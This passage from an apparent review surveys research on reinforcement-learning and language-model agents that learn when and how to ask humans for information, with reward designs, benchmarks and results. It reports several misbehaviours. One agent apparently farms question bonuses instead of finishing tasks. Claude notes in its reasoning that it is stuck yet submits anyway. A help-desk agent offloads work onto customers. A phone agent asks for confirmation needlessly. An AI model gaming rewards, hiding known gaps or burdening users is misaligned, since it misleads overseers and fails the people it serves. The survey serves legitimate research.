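6. If the reply is new and ends up in the instruction's group, the agent receives a bonus on top of any reward from the task. In Q-BabyAI the bonus is 0.1.

The comparison in step 5 measures overlap in wording, not in meaning. It works well when the oracle uses similar wording for related facts, as a program does, but a person might describe the same object in different words each time.

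### Two questions in the box game

Suppose each of the four boxes now holds a different toy, and the agent doesn't know which toy is Mary's. The oracle can answer questions about what Mary's toy looks like and where each kind of toy is, but it has no entry for "Where's Mary's toy?" The agent can instead ask what Mary's toy looks like, then ask where that kind of toy is. Liu and colleagues use a similar chain of questions in their conference slides.

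The instruction "find Mary's toy" contains one adjective ("Mary's") and one noun ("toy"). The pointer limits the agent to combining these with one of two function words, so it has two possible questions instead of 1,056. It soon asks "What's Mary's toy?" and learns that it is a green ball. The reply overlaps with the instruction, so it joins the instruction's group, and the agent receives a reward of 0.1.

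The group now contains the adjectives "Mary's" and "green" and the nouns "toy" and "ball", which allow eight questions. One of them is "Where's green ball?" The oracle replies that the green ball is in the blue box, and the agent receives another 0.1. It then opens the blue box and earns the reward of 1.

An agent choosing at random from all 1,056 questions would ask these two in order about once in 1.1 million attempts. With the pointer, the chance is ½ × ⅛, or one in sixteen. The agent earns the bonuses even if it opens the wrong box, so it can learn to ask before it has learned to use the answers. Once it asks both questions regularly, the right box is in its notes in every episode, and it can learn to go there.

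The agent chooses each word independently, so its second question may be about a "green toy" or "Mary's ball". It has to learn from experience that these combinations bring no useful reply.

### Success rates

Q-BabyAI has four basic tasks:

- **Object in Box:** find a named person's toy in one of two suitcases.
- **Danger:** reach a target without stepping on tiles of a dangerous colour.
- **Go to Favorite:** find someone's favourite toy in one of nine rooms.
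- **Open Door:** find which of three keys opens a door. The oracle answers usefully only when the agent is next to the door.

In the first two tasks, a mistake ends the episode. In the other two, the agent can also succeed by searching or by trying every key. Colours, names and positions change with each episode, so the agent can't memorize the answers. Higher levels combine two, three or all four tasks.

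| Task | Agent that can't ask | Ordinary agent that can ask | AFK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Danger | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Go to Favorite | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Open Door | 99.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Object in Box + Danger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Object in Box + Go to Favorite | 0.1% | 0.6% | 94.3% |
| Object in Box + Open Door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Danger + Go to Favorite | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
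| Danger + Open Door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Go to Favorite + Open Door | 84.1% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Three tasks (four combinations) | 0 to 4.3% | 0 to 4.4% | 0 to 4.8% |
| All four tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The baselines' 50% matches guessing between two suitcases. Nearly every agent succeeds in Go to Favorite and Open Door, but asking saves time. AFK found the favourite toy in 17 steps on average, compared with 30 for the agent that couldn't ask, and opened the door in 21 steps instead of 26.

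On the paired task Object in Box + Open Door, both baselines scored zero, although an agent that found the key by trial and error and then guessed the suitcase would succeed about half the time. The baselines failed to learn even the part of the task that needs no questions, so the 99-point gap overstates the value of the answers themselves. For Go to Favorite + Open Door, Liu and colleagues report 84.1% and 94.0% for the baselines in the main results but 10.8% and 10.2% in the appendix. The lower figures fit better with the baselines' episode lengths, which averaged about 203 steps, compared with 67 for AFK.

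To find out which additions mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and tested the agent on five tasks. The full agent averaged 99.8% success. It averaged 87.9% without the pointer, 76.4% without the notebook, and 74.1% without the bonus. In Object in Box, which requires a chain of questions, removing any of the three reduced the agent to guessing. In Danger and Go to Favorite, no removal lowered success by more than about six points. On Object in Box + Open Door, removing either the notebook or the bonus left the agent succeeding about half the time, as one would expect if it opened the door and then guessed the suitcase. Oddly, the agent without the pointer reached 90.5% on this pair, even though it failed at Object in Box alone.

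AFK's questions were mostly relevant. On Object in Box + Open Door, where five questions are useful, 80% of the questions it asked were useful, and it asked 82% of the questions it needed. It was less reliable on unfamiliar combinations. After training on two other pairs of tasks, it succeeded in 22.1% of Object in Box + Danger episodes and asked more questions than after training on that pair directly.

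### Where AFK fails

AFK never succeeded at Danger + Open Door, although this pair needs only two useful questions, fewer than any other pair. It also failed at nearly everything on the third and fourth levels. Liu and colleagues blame the complexity of these tasks and the rarity of rewards. The bonus helps the agent learn to ask questions, but not to carry out a long sequence of movements.

Their other environment, Q-TextWorld, shows a problem with the bonus itself. In this text game, the agent must collect ingredients in a kitchen and sometimes cut them in the right way. The vocabulary allows 11,970 three-word combinations.

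| Task | Agent that can't ask | Ordinary agent that can ask | AFK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one ingredient | 75.1% | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| Take two ingredients | 24.0% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Take one and cut it | 24.6% | 22.9% | 43.5% |
| Take two and cut them | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

There are three ways to cut an ingredient, and a wrong choice ends the game. An agent that finds the ingredient 75% of the time and then guesses how to cut it would succeed 25% of the time, about as often as the two baselines did. AFK succeeded more often, though its results varied widely between training runs.

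On the last task, AFK's total reward rose during training while its success rate stayed at zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that the agent kept asking new questions to collect bonuses. The kitchen contains many objects to ask about. Future rewards also count for less in this environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth only 35% as much as one now. If the bonus is 0.1, as in Q-BabyAI, four quick questions can be worth more to the agent than a finished meal ten steps later.

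A person would mind answering such questions, but here a lookup table answers them. AFK has no penalty for asking beyond the time a question takes, and its bonus rewards the agent for asking.

### Yes-or-no questions and a random oracle

*Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent less information per answer. The agent moves through rooms with coloured doors to reach a green goal square. It queries the oracle before every move, so it has to learn what to ask but not when. Each query is a statement, such as "red door is closed" or "green goal is north", and the oracle answers whether it is true.

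The agent builds its statement word by word. The researchers first trained this part of the network on every sentence that their small grammar allows, so it did not have to discover grammar from reward. The oracle also rewarded the statements themselves during training:

| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| It describes exactly one object in the environment, truly or falsely | +0.2 |
| It is grammatical but doesn't pick out a single object | 0 |
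| It is ungrammatical | −0.2 |

The agent trained in an environment with two small rooms, then continued learning in one with four larger rooms, where it no longer received the reward of 0.2 for describing an object. The scores below are average rewards. The reward is close to 1 when the agent reaches the goal quickly and 0 when it doesn't reach it. In the last column, the oracle answers at random.

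| Agent | Two rooms | Four rooms | Four rooms, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't ask | 0.737 | 0.202 | not applicable |
| Asks | 0.803 | 0.711 | 0.565 |
| Asks, and the answers adjust how it processes images | 0.770 | 0.504 | 0.258 |

The agent that asked questions kept most of its performance in the harder environment, while the agent that couldn't ask lost most of its own. When random answers replaced true ones, the asking agent's score fell from 0.711 to 0.565, which Murphy and colleagues take as a sign that it was using the answers to some extent. But its advantage over the agent that couldn't ask fell only from 0.509 to 0.363, so about 71% of the advantage remained with random answers. Perhaps the rewards for describing objects taught the agent to recognize doors and goals, which would help it whatever the oracle answered. The scores also varied considerably across the seven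 runs. In the alternative design (the last row), the advantage was smaller, but random answers removed most of it, so that agent seems to have relied more on the answers.

Murphy and colleagues also read the dialogues and found that most of the statements concerned the green goal, probably because it was the only object present in every environment and therefore safe to mention. Sometimes the agent's behaviour made sense, as when it asked whether the goal was to the south, heard that it was, and turned south. At other times it seemed to ignore the answer, though it may have stored the information and used it later. The researchers considered adding a term to the training objective that would tie actions more closely to questions, but it took too much computation. People can read the agent's questions, but the questions don't necessarily explain what it does next, which weakens one of the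 arguments for questions in words.

### Getting an agent to ask at all

The most direct evidence of the exploration problem comes from an agent that had to learn when to query but not how to word the query. Nottingham, Pyla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent on custom levels of NetHack, a dungeon game with an extensive online wiki. The agent carries two weapons and meets four types of monster. Two types each resist one of the weapons, and both weapons work equally well against the other two. The agent has a single query action, which makes a pretrained question-answering model look up the resistances of nearby monsters in the wiki.

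Even so, the agent took nearly eight times longer to learn to use the information. Nottingham and colleagues then forced it to query with 25% probability at the start of training and reduced this to zero over the first five million steps. With this change, the agent learned as quickly as one that always had the information.

| Agent | Monsters killed per episode | Right weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Has no information | 2.16 | 55% |
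| Can query | 2.25 | 89% |
| Can query, with forced queries early on | 2.28 | 95% |
| Always has the information | 2.34 | 98% |

Perfect information was worth only 0.18 extra monsters per episode, which helps explain why the agent was slow to discover the value of information. In terms of the box game, forced queries keep p high until u has grown. But the agent never became very selective. Only 67% of its queries were about monsters for which the choice of weapon mattered, and random querying would have given about 50% if all four types were equally common.

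A designer can also train the agent to use answers before it learns when to ask. *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) does this with a program that answers a teacher's questions about films. Before answering, the program may ask one question of its own, such as what the teacher means by a misspelled sentence. The researchers fixed the type of question in advance. For the first half of training, they trained only the part that gives answers, then trained it together with the part that decides whether to ask.

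This work is also an early example of penalizing agents for asking questions in words, although Armstrong-Crews and Veloso had already penalized consulting an oracle in 2007. Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted between 0 and 2 for asking, to represent the teacher's patience. A right answer is worth two points more than a wrong one, so asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than half the penalty. At a penalty of 0.5, for example, it must raise the chance by more than 25 percentage points. As the penalty rose, the program asked less often, and programs that already had the relevant facts stopped asking at lower penalties than those that lacked them.

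Questions can also help an agent explore without telling it anything it needs to know. In *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration guided by natural language* (2023), Guo, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to choose from 256 ready-made yes-or-no questions about objects on a table. The agent receives a small reward whenever its action changes the answer, for instance by pushing one ball to the left of another. The reward encourages the agent to move things around, and using ready-made questions avoids the problem of composing them.

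### What language models have changed

Language models make most of this machinery unnecessary. They can write grammatical questions and understand the replies before any reinforcement learning begins, so both p and u start well above zero. Designers no longer have to restrict an agent to three-word queries or to the words in its notes, or answer it from a table that recognizes only exact phrases.

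It is still difficult to know when to ask, and to reward a question whose benefit appears only later. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) notes that useful questions are rare early in training, and rewards a question directly if its answer reveals missing information, much as AFK's bonus did. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model, when left to choose, asked for clarification more often on clear requests (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%). Its reward for a question depends on how much the reply raises the probability of the correct final answer, so an agent can't earn it by collecting new but useless facts, as AFK apparently did in the kitchen.

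## Free-text questions from agents built on language models

Unlike AFK, a language model can already combine words into questions, so it only has to learn when to ask and what is worth asking. It learns both poorly from the reward for finishing a task, so researchers have tried rewarding the questions themselves.

### Which cup?

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring "the cup" and put it on the coffee table, but the house contains two red cups, two green ones and a white one. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ask-to-Act task, which is built from requests like this. A simulated robot has to explore the house, find the candidates, work out which one the person means and deliver it, asking as few questions as possible. The candidates may differ in appearance, location,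 size or some combination of these.

The robot runs on a small model with half a billion parameters that processes images and text. At each step, the model writes either the name of one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, or a question. It can ask three forms of yes-or-no question: "Is it the red cup?", "Is the object on the kitchen counter?" and "Is it the small cup?" This is similar to the menu in *DialFRED*, where the robot chose a question type and an object. Restricting the questions let the researchers compute the answers and rewards in advance, instead of running a second language model throughout 50 million training steps.

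That second model, Llama 3, supplies much of the reward. It reads a description of the house, the request and the object the person wants, then lists the subgoals and the best sequences of questions. The robot's rewards are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot completes the task | +10 |
| It reaches a subgoal | +2.5 |
| It asks a useful question | +1 in total, divided equally among the questions the task requires |
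| It asks a question beyond its budget | −0.05 |
| It takes a step | −0.01 |

If a task requires three questions, the robot earns a bonus of 0.33 for each of the first three useful ones and nothing for any after that. A question counts as useful only if it narrows down the remaining candidates, so when all the cups are on one table, "Is it on the table?" earns nothing. Because the total is limited, the robot can't keep collecting bonuses as AFK apparently did.

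The researchers also trained the robot without some of the rewards to find out which ones mattered. Both tests used unfamiliar houses, and the harder test required more questions per task than training did. The last column gives the ratio of questions asked to questions needed, first for the easier test and then for the harder one.

| Training | Success, easier test | Success, harder test | Questions asked per question needed |
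|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 and 0 |
| Rewards for subgoals, none for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 and 2.9 |
| All rewards, but the robot can't ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 and 0 |
| All rewards | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 |

A program that picked a candidate at random and then moved it perfectly succeeded in 37.3% and 23.7% of tasks. The robot rewarded only for subgoals learned to ask questions, about three to four times as many as it needed, but it gained nothing from the answers and did slightly worse than the program.

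The fully trained robot also did better than other systems that had to explore the house. GPT-4o, a much larger model, succeeded in 61.8% and 49.2% of tasks when given worked examples and a written record of what it had found so far. A copy of the robot's model trained to imitate 40,000 successful runs reached 48.2% and 34.1%. A later version of the paper reports a smaller margin over the baselines, 10.4 to 16.5 percentage points. With worked examples and a complete list of the objects in the house, GPT-4o succeeded about 95% of the time, so much of the difficulty was finding the cups and keeping track of them.

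Ramrakhya and colleagues also varied the budget, from exactly the number of questions a task requires to four more. With larger budgets, the robot asked more questions and succeeded more often. Each question over the budget subtracts only 0.06 from the reward (including the penalty for the step), while success adds 10, so an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by a percentage point or two. This small penalty helps explain why the robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed.

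### Gaps that appear only during the work

Every request in Ask-to-Act is ambiguous, and the robot only has to look around to see how. In office work, a request may seem clear at first. An agent asked to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database may start work and discover only from the data that no one has defined "quick."

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with gaps of this kind. Half are software engineering tasks and half require a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Annotators took the tasks from existing benchmarks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Of these gaps, called *blockers*, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

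The agent has a tool called ask_human, which accepts a question in any wording. A language model compares the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. If the question is too vague to target a blocker, or is about something else, the tool returns "irrelevant question".

Agents discover most of the blockers only while working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 11% of the blockers when it had only the description of an SQL task, and 61% when it could explore the database.

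The benchmark scores an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two fractions:

- *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker
- *recall*, the share of the task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five blockers, an agent that resolves four of them with five questions has 80% precision and 80% recall, so its Ask-F1 is also 80%. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve the same four still has 80% recall, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

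The researchers tested four of the strongest models available in early 2026, though their developers have since released better ones. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
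| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

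(Elsewhere in the paper, the best scores with questions are 38% for SQL and 12% for software.)

The pass rates fall so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker. An agent that resolves each of four blockers with a probability of 0.6 resolves all four only 13% of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents could rarely pass by guessing. In ordinary work a sensible guess is often good enough, so these scores show how agents perform when they need to ask, and are a weaker guide to how often they fail in general.

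In software engineering, no model resolved more than 37% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill gaps with the usual solution and carry on.

### Noticing a gap and not asking

To find out why the agents failed, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly did not detect that information was missing. They formed a wrong belief early and acted on it confidently, and giving them the ask_human tool hardly changed this. Gemini detected more of the missing information in the SQL tasks, but only 36% of its questions there targeted a blocker, because many were too broad.

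In 45% of the failures that the classifier filed under "alignment", Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Recognizing a gap is evidently a separate skill from acting on it, so a better sense of uncertainty would not have been enough in these runs.

The researchers tested reinforcement learning as a remedy, using Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 others from each domain. Ask-F1 is hard to use directly as a reward because it is available only at the end of a run, so they broke it into parts:

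| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent asks a question that targets a blocker | +0.3 |
| It asks an irrelevant question, or one about a blocker it has already resolved | −0.1 |
| The run ends | The share of blockers the agent found, from 0 to 1 |

In a task with four blockers, resolving one earns a reward of 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a question that resolves none loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of resolving a blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold suits models that ask too few questions, but a busy person might object to an agent whose questions fail to resolve a blocker five times out of six.

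*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software engineering tasks. The model also passed more tasks, although the reward did not depend on passing them. Training only on SQL tasks improved the model's questions in software engineering, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer supports this, but both domains use the same three types of blocker and the same program to judge questions, so some of the gain may come from learning what kinds of information the annotators tend to hide. The experiment also used a different model from Claude, so it doesn't show whether the same training would fix Claude's habit of carrying on after it notices missing information.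 And the reward requires a complete list of what is missing from each task. Preparing these lists took several rounds of human review.

### Copying an expert before learning from reward

Even a small model that starts with no knowledge of language can benefit from free-text questions. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with only 5 million parameters, starting from random weights. Such an agent can at first neither phrase a question nor understand an answer, which is the problem AFK faced. They solved it by having the agent copy an expert first.

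In their dialogue environment, the agent receives a household request that leaves out details, such as where to put an object, how many are needed, or whether to clean, heat or cool it first. The agent can take up to 50 physical actions and ask up to eight questions in any wording. A language model answers the questions from a list of facts the agent can't see, which includes the missing details, where objects are, and how to use the appliances.

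The agent learned in two stages:

1. It copied the commands and questions from 2,612 successful runs by the expert, a language model with 26 billion parameters.
2. It practised on its own and improved by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the environment.

On 134 unseen tasks, the agent averaged 74.4% success across three random seeds, compared with 67.9% for the expert it had copied, a difference of about nine tasks. An agent can surpass its expert because it copies only successful runs and then learns from its own mistakes.

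In a variant, the agent kept receiving lessons from the expert during the second stage. After the same amount of practice, this agent solved 83.3% of the 60 validation tasks, while the agent that learned from reward alone in that stage solved 93.3%. The expert's lessons helped the agent get started but seem to have held it back later.

The agent uses both main kinds of help in this field. It trains on an expert's actions as labels, and during a task it asks for facts and uses them as inputs. The result is therefore good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show what the questions contributed. Sorokin and colleagues did not measure whether the agent asked for the information that was missing, so the improvement in the second stage could have come from better questions, better execution of the household tasks, or both.

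### Asking too much

Copying an expert's questions can also produce an agent that asks all the time. In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate a phone using nine possible actions, including tapping, typing and *call_user*. The agent should call the user when an instruction is vague, when an app asks for a login, or before it pays for something or deletes a file. In many of these calls, the agent is asking for permission. The answer to "Shall I pay?" changes what the agent is allowed to do, even though it may contain no new fact.

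Training began with supervised learning on 975 situations that called for a question and 3,000 ordinary steps that didn't. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that was the sum of three scores:

- Format: 1 if the output has the required structure, −1 if it doesn't.
- Type of action: 1 if it matches the action a human annotator chose, 0 if it doesn't.
- Details: 1 for tapping in the right place, for example, or between 0 and 1 for a question, depending on how closely its words match a reference question.

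An agent that calls the user when it should have tapped a button loses the action-type score. The third score is cruder, because a good question also loses reward if its wording differs from the reference.

Ai and colleagues tested the model on 190 instructions and had about 200 people, recruited in places such as stations and shopping malls, rate the results from 0 to 5.

| Training | Asked correctly at the right time | Completed the task | Satisfaction |
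|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65% | 2.65% | 1.10 |
| Supervised learning only | 27.9% | 2.15% | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| Both | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

After supervised learning alone, the agent used call_user to ask for confirmation even when the user clearly wanted it to continue. Participants complained that the repeated calls didn't help with the task. Adding reinforcement learning reduced the unnecessary calls and nearly doubled the share of correct ones. Reinforcement learning alone barely taught the agent to ask, presumably because it rarely tried call_user and so was rarely rewarded for it.

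The best of the other phone agents asked correctly in only 5.8% of cases, so asking improved a lot, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 6.3% for the best competing system to 7.9%. Agents tapped in the wrong place, opened the wrong app or misunderstood what was on the screen, and no answer from the user could fix those errors. Nguyen and colleagues' navigation agent had a similar problem when it couldn't reach a subgoal a few steps away.

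### Asking vaguely

A person may still give a useful answer to a vague request, but they have to work out what the agent needs. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, measured how much difference this makes. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, and their experts were ten experienced players.

The agent lacks two kinds of knowledge. It may not know the rule that mining stone requires a pickaxe. Even with a pickaxe, it may wander the surface because it doesn't know that digging down is the best way to find stone. A game wiki could supply the rule, but the advice to dig down depends on seeing what the agent is doing wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore have the agent ask experts for their reasoning, and the answers can include suggestions about what to do as well as facts.

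In the researchers' framework, AHCE, the agent first tries to solve a problem by itself and asks the expert for help after failing more than three times in a row. A separate language model then questions the expert, follows up when needed and turns the replies into a plan. The researchers trained this questioner by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that take several facts to answer, so it learned how to draw on an outside source without learning anything about Minecraft.

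They compared AHCE with an agent that had no help, and with one that simply showed the expert a log of its past actions and asked for guidance. The times are the average number of seconds the expert spent reading and answering.

| Method | Success, medium tasks | Expert's time | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 81.0 s | 68% | 310.1 s |
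| AHCE, 7-billion-parameter questioner | 94% | 57.2 s | 78% | 122.3 s |
| AHCE, 32-billion-parameter questioner | 96% | 32.7 s | 82% | 79.4 s |

On hard tasks, the unprocessed log alone produced a gain of 58 percentage points. The larger questioner increased the gain to 72 points and reduced the expert's time by about three quarters. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of specific questions from that of the plan, since the agent with the log had neither. The questioner may have helped most by tidying up the expert's advice, which can be incomplete or badly organized.

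AHCE also has a simple remedy for agents that notice a problem and carry on. It counts failures and asks the expert when the count reaches a threshold, so the agent can't choose to submit a bad answer instead. In the stone pickaxe task, raising the threshold from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate dropped sharply because the agent often got into situations it could not recover from.

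### When training stops improving the questions

Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's success rate without making its questions more informative. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents rewarded only for the final outcome. The cause is a milder form of the problem that made earlier agents stop asking. A language model starts with some ability to ask good questions and use the answers, but when either ability is weak, improving the other brings little extra reward.

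Zou and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let I be the amount of useful information that the agent's questions would give a perfect reasoner, and C the amount that the agent itself absorbs. When both are low, and under several technical assumptions, one training update can improve them by at most about

- ηαC for I
- η(β₁I + β₂C) for C

where η is the size of the update and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. Each bound shrinks as I and C do, so an agent that starts with low values of both stays there for many updates. The researchers call this *information self-locking*.

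One of their tests used MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or another medical answer. They replaced all the patient's replies with the word "Unknown". Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the agent's score from 41.25% to 30.5%. After training, it lowered the score from 61% to 55.5%, so the trained agent kept about nine tenths of its score without learning anything from the patient. The trained agent was also more likely to stick to its first opinion. It may have become better at reasoning from the facts it had at the start, but its questions did not become more informative during training.

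The remedy, AReW, labels the individual steps of each run. A question gets +1 if the reply reveals something new and −1 if it doesn't. The agent also states its confidence in each possible answer after every reply, and this step gets +1 if its confidence in the correct answer rises and −1 if it falls. The algorithm then adjusts the *advantage* of each step, an estimate of how much better that step was than the agent's usual behaviour:

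- For a positive label, add λ divided by the number of positive labels in the run.
- For a negative label, subtract λ divided by the number of negative labels.

λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If a run has two informative questions and three uninformative ones, each informative question gains λ/2 and each uninformative one loses λ/3. The adjustments add up to zero, so the agent can't increase its total by asking more questions.

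In experiments with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, AReW did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in 27 of 28 comparisons. With the smaller model, the score rose from 50.5% to 61.25% on MediQ and from 21.3% to 42.3% on a set of hard troubleshooting conversations. This model gained most on a task where the agent has to infer a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items. Labelling only the questions raised the score from 18.3% to 32%, and also labelling how the agent used the answers raised it to 80.3%.

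According to the theory, the labels only have to be right more often than wrong, after weighting each step by its influence on training. The researchers tested this by reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels at random, which lowered the score in the preference task from 80.3% to 40%, 65% and 31.3% respectively. All three scores are above the 18.3% from ordinary training, but the uneven decline suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

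Zou and colleagues found another shortcut in a simulated telephone help desk, where both the agent and the customer can make repairs. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved the problems a customer could fix but few of the others. After 70 training steps, AReW had raised the average reward from 0.2 to 0.5, and the agent did more of the work itself.

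## What each kind of request costs the person who answers

A count of queries treats "turn left" and a full account of a kitchen as the same amount of work. The total time that an agent takes from a person is closer to

L + N × (I + U + A)

where L is the time the person spends learning the interface beforehand and N is the number of queries. For each query, I is the interruption (stopping other work and getting back to it afterwards), U is the time it takes to understand the agent's situation, and A is the time it takes to produce the answer.

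Most experiments cover only one of these terms. Budgets in action advising and the request counts for CUR, GOAL and SUB concern N, while ILIAD's table of teacher effort concerns L. The table below compares the other demands, based only on what each design requires of the person.

| Request | What the person has to understand | What the person has to produce | What the person has to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
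| Oracle action | The agent's exact state and its task | One of the agent's own commands | The commands, or a device for giving them |
| Activity description | Everything the agent has just done | A sentence | Very little |
| Subgoal | Roughly where the agent is, and the way from there | A place or object to head for | What the agent is able to reach |
| Scene information | The part of the scene that the menu entry covers | A fact, or a list of facts | What the menu entries mean |
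| Natural-language information request | Often just the question | A fact | Very little |

A question in the agent's own words can save the person the most work in understanding the agent's situation, because the agent has already worked out what it needs to know. For example, someone can say which box holds Mary's toy without knowing where the agent is standing. If the question is vague, the person has to work out what the agent needs, as the Minecraft players had to do by reading through a log of the agent's actions.

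### When a fact takes less effort than a series of actions

Suppose that a person takes 3 seconds to give an action and 15 to give a fact, including the time for understanding, and that each interruption adds 10 seconds. With these invented numbers, an action request takes 13 seconds in all and a fact request takes 25. A fact saves time once it replaces two action requests, which would take 26 seconds.

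If the person is already watching the agent, interruptions cost nothing. The times are then 3 and 15 seconds, and the fact has to replace more than five action requests. For any interruption time I, the break-even number is

(15 + I) / (3 + I)

which is 5 when I is zero, 1.9 when it is 10 seconds and 1.2 when it is a minute. The more an interruption disrupts the person's work, the less it matters how long the answer itself takes.

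The total time also depends on how the requests are spaced. If the person stays after one interruption and gives k actions in a row, the total is 10 + 3k seconds, so a fact again has to replace more than five actions. Oracle actions therefore suit an agent that needs help in short bursts, while facts suit one that would otherwise interrupt at scattered moments through the day.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off in a simpler task, teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. A person could label one word, pick out and label the most positive or most negative word in a list, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The answer times come from a crowdsourced study of people, and the question counts come from simulated annotators. The last column multiplies the two.

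| Question | Time per answer | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word out of four | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking takes slightly less of the person's time, so a researcher who counted only questions would choose the slower method. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had the program choose questions by expected information gain per second of the person's time, which cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. This was a classification task with no actions or rewards, so the figures don't apply to an agent in a building, but the same calculation would work there if someone measured how long people take to answer.

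### Timing and surveying real people

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions.

| What the robot asked for | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement | Is this a correct way to pour? | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
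| A demonstration | How do I add salt, starting from here? | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| A fact about the task | Does the bottle have to start at this angle? | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

A demonstration, which is a whole sequence of oracle actions, took more than three times as long to give as a fact. Some participants didn't understand a fact question until an experimenter repeated it, and excluding those participants lowers the average for facts to 4.1 seconds. Judgements were the quickest to give, but the robot first had to act out the movement while the person watched. With both columns added together, a judgement took 17.4 seconds, a fact 16.7 and a demonstration 31.4.

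Ten of the 18 participants found judgements easiest to give, five chose facts and three chose demonstrations, but these differences were not statistically significant. The robot asked for only one kind of help with each skill, so some of the difference may come from the skills themselves.

The facts were quick to give partly because the robot had reduced each one to a yes-or-no question. This format also lost information. One participant said the right pouring height depended on the circumstances. Another answered yes and explained only in the questionnaire that the answer held for a full box of cereal. In a separate experiment, 12 people who were learning tasks from videos asked mostly about facts of this kind (82% of their questions), usually in yes-or-no form.

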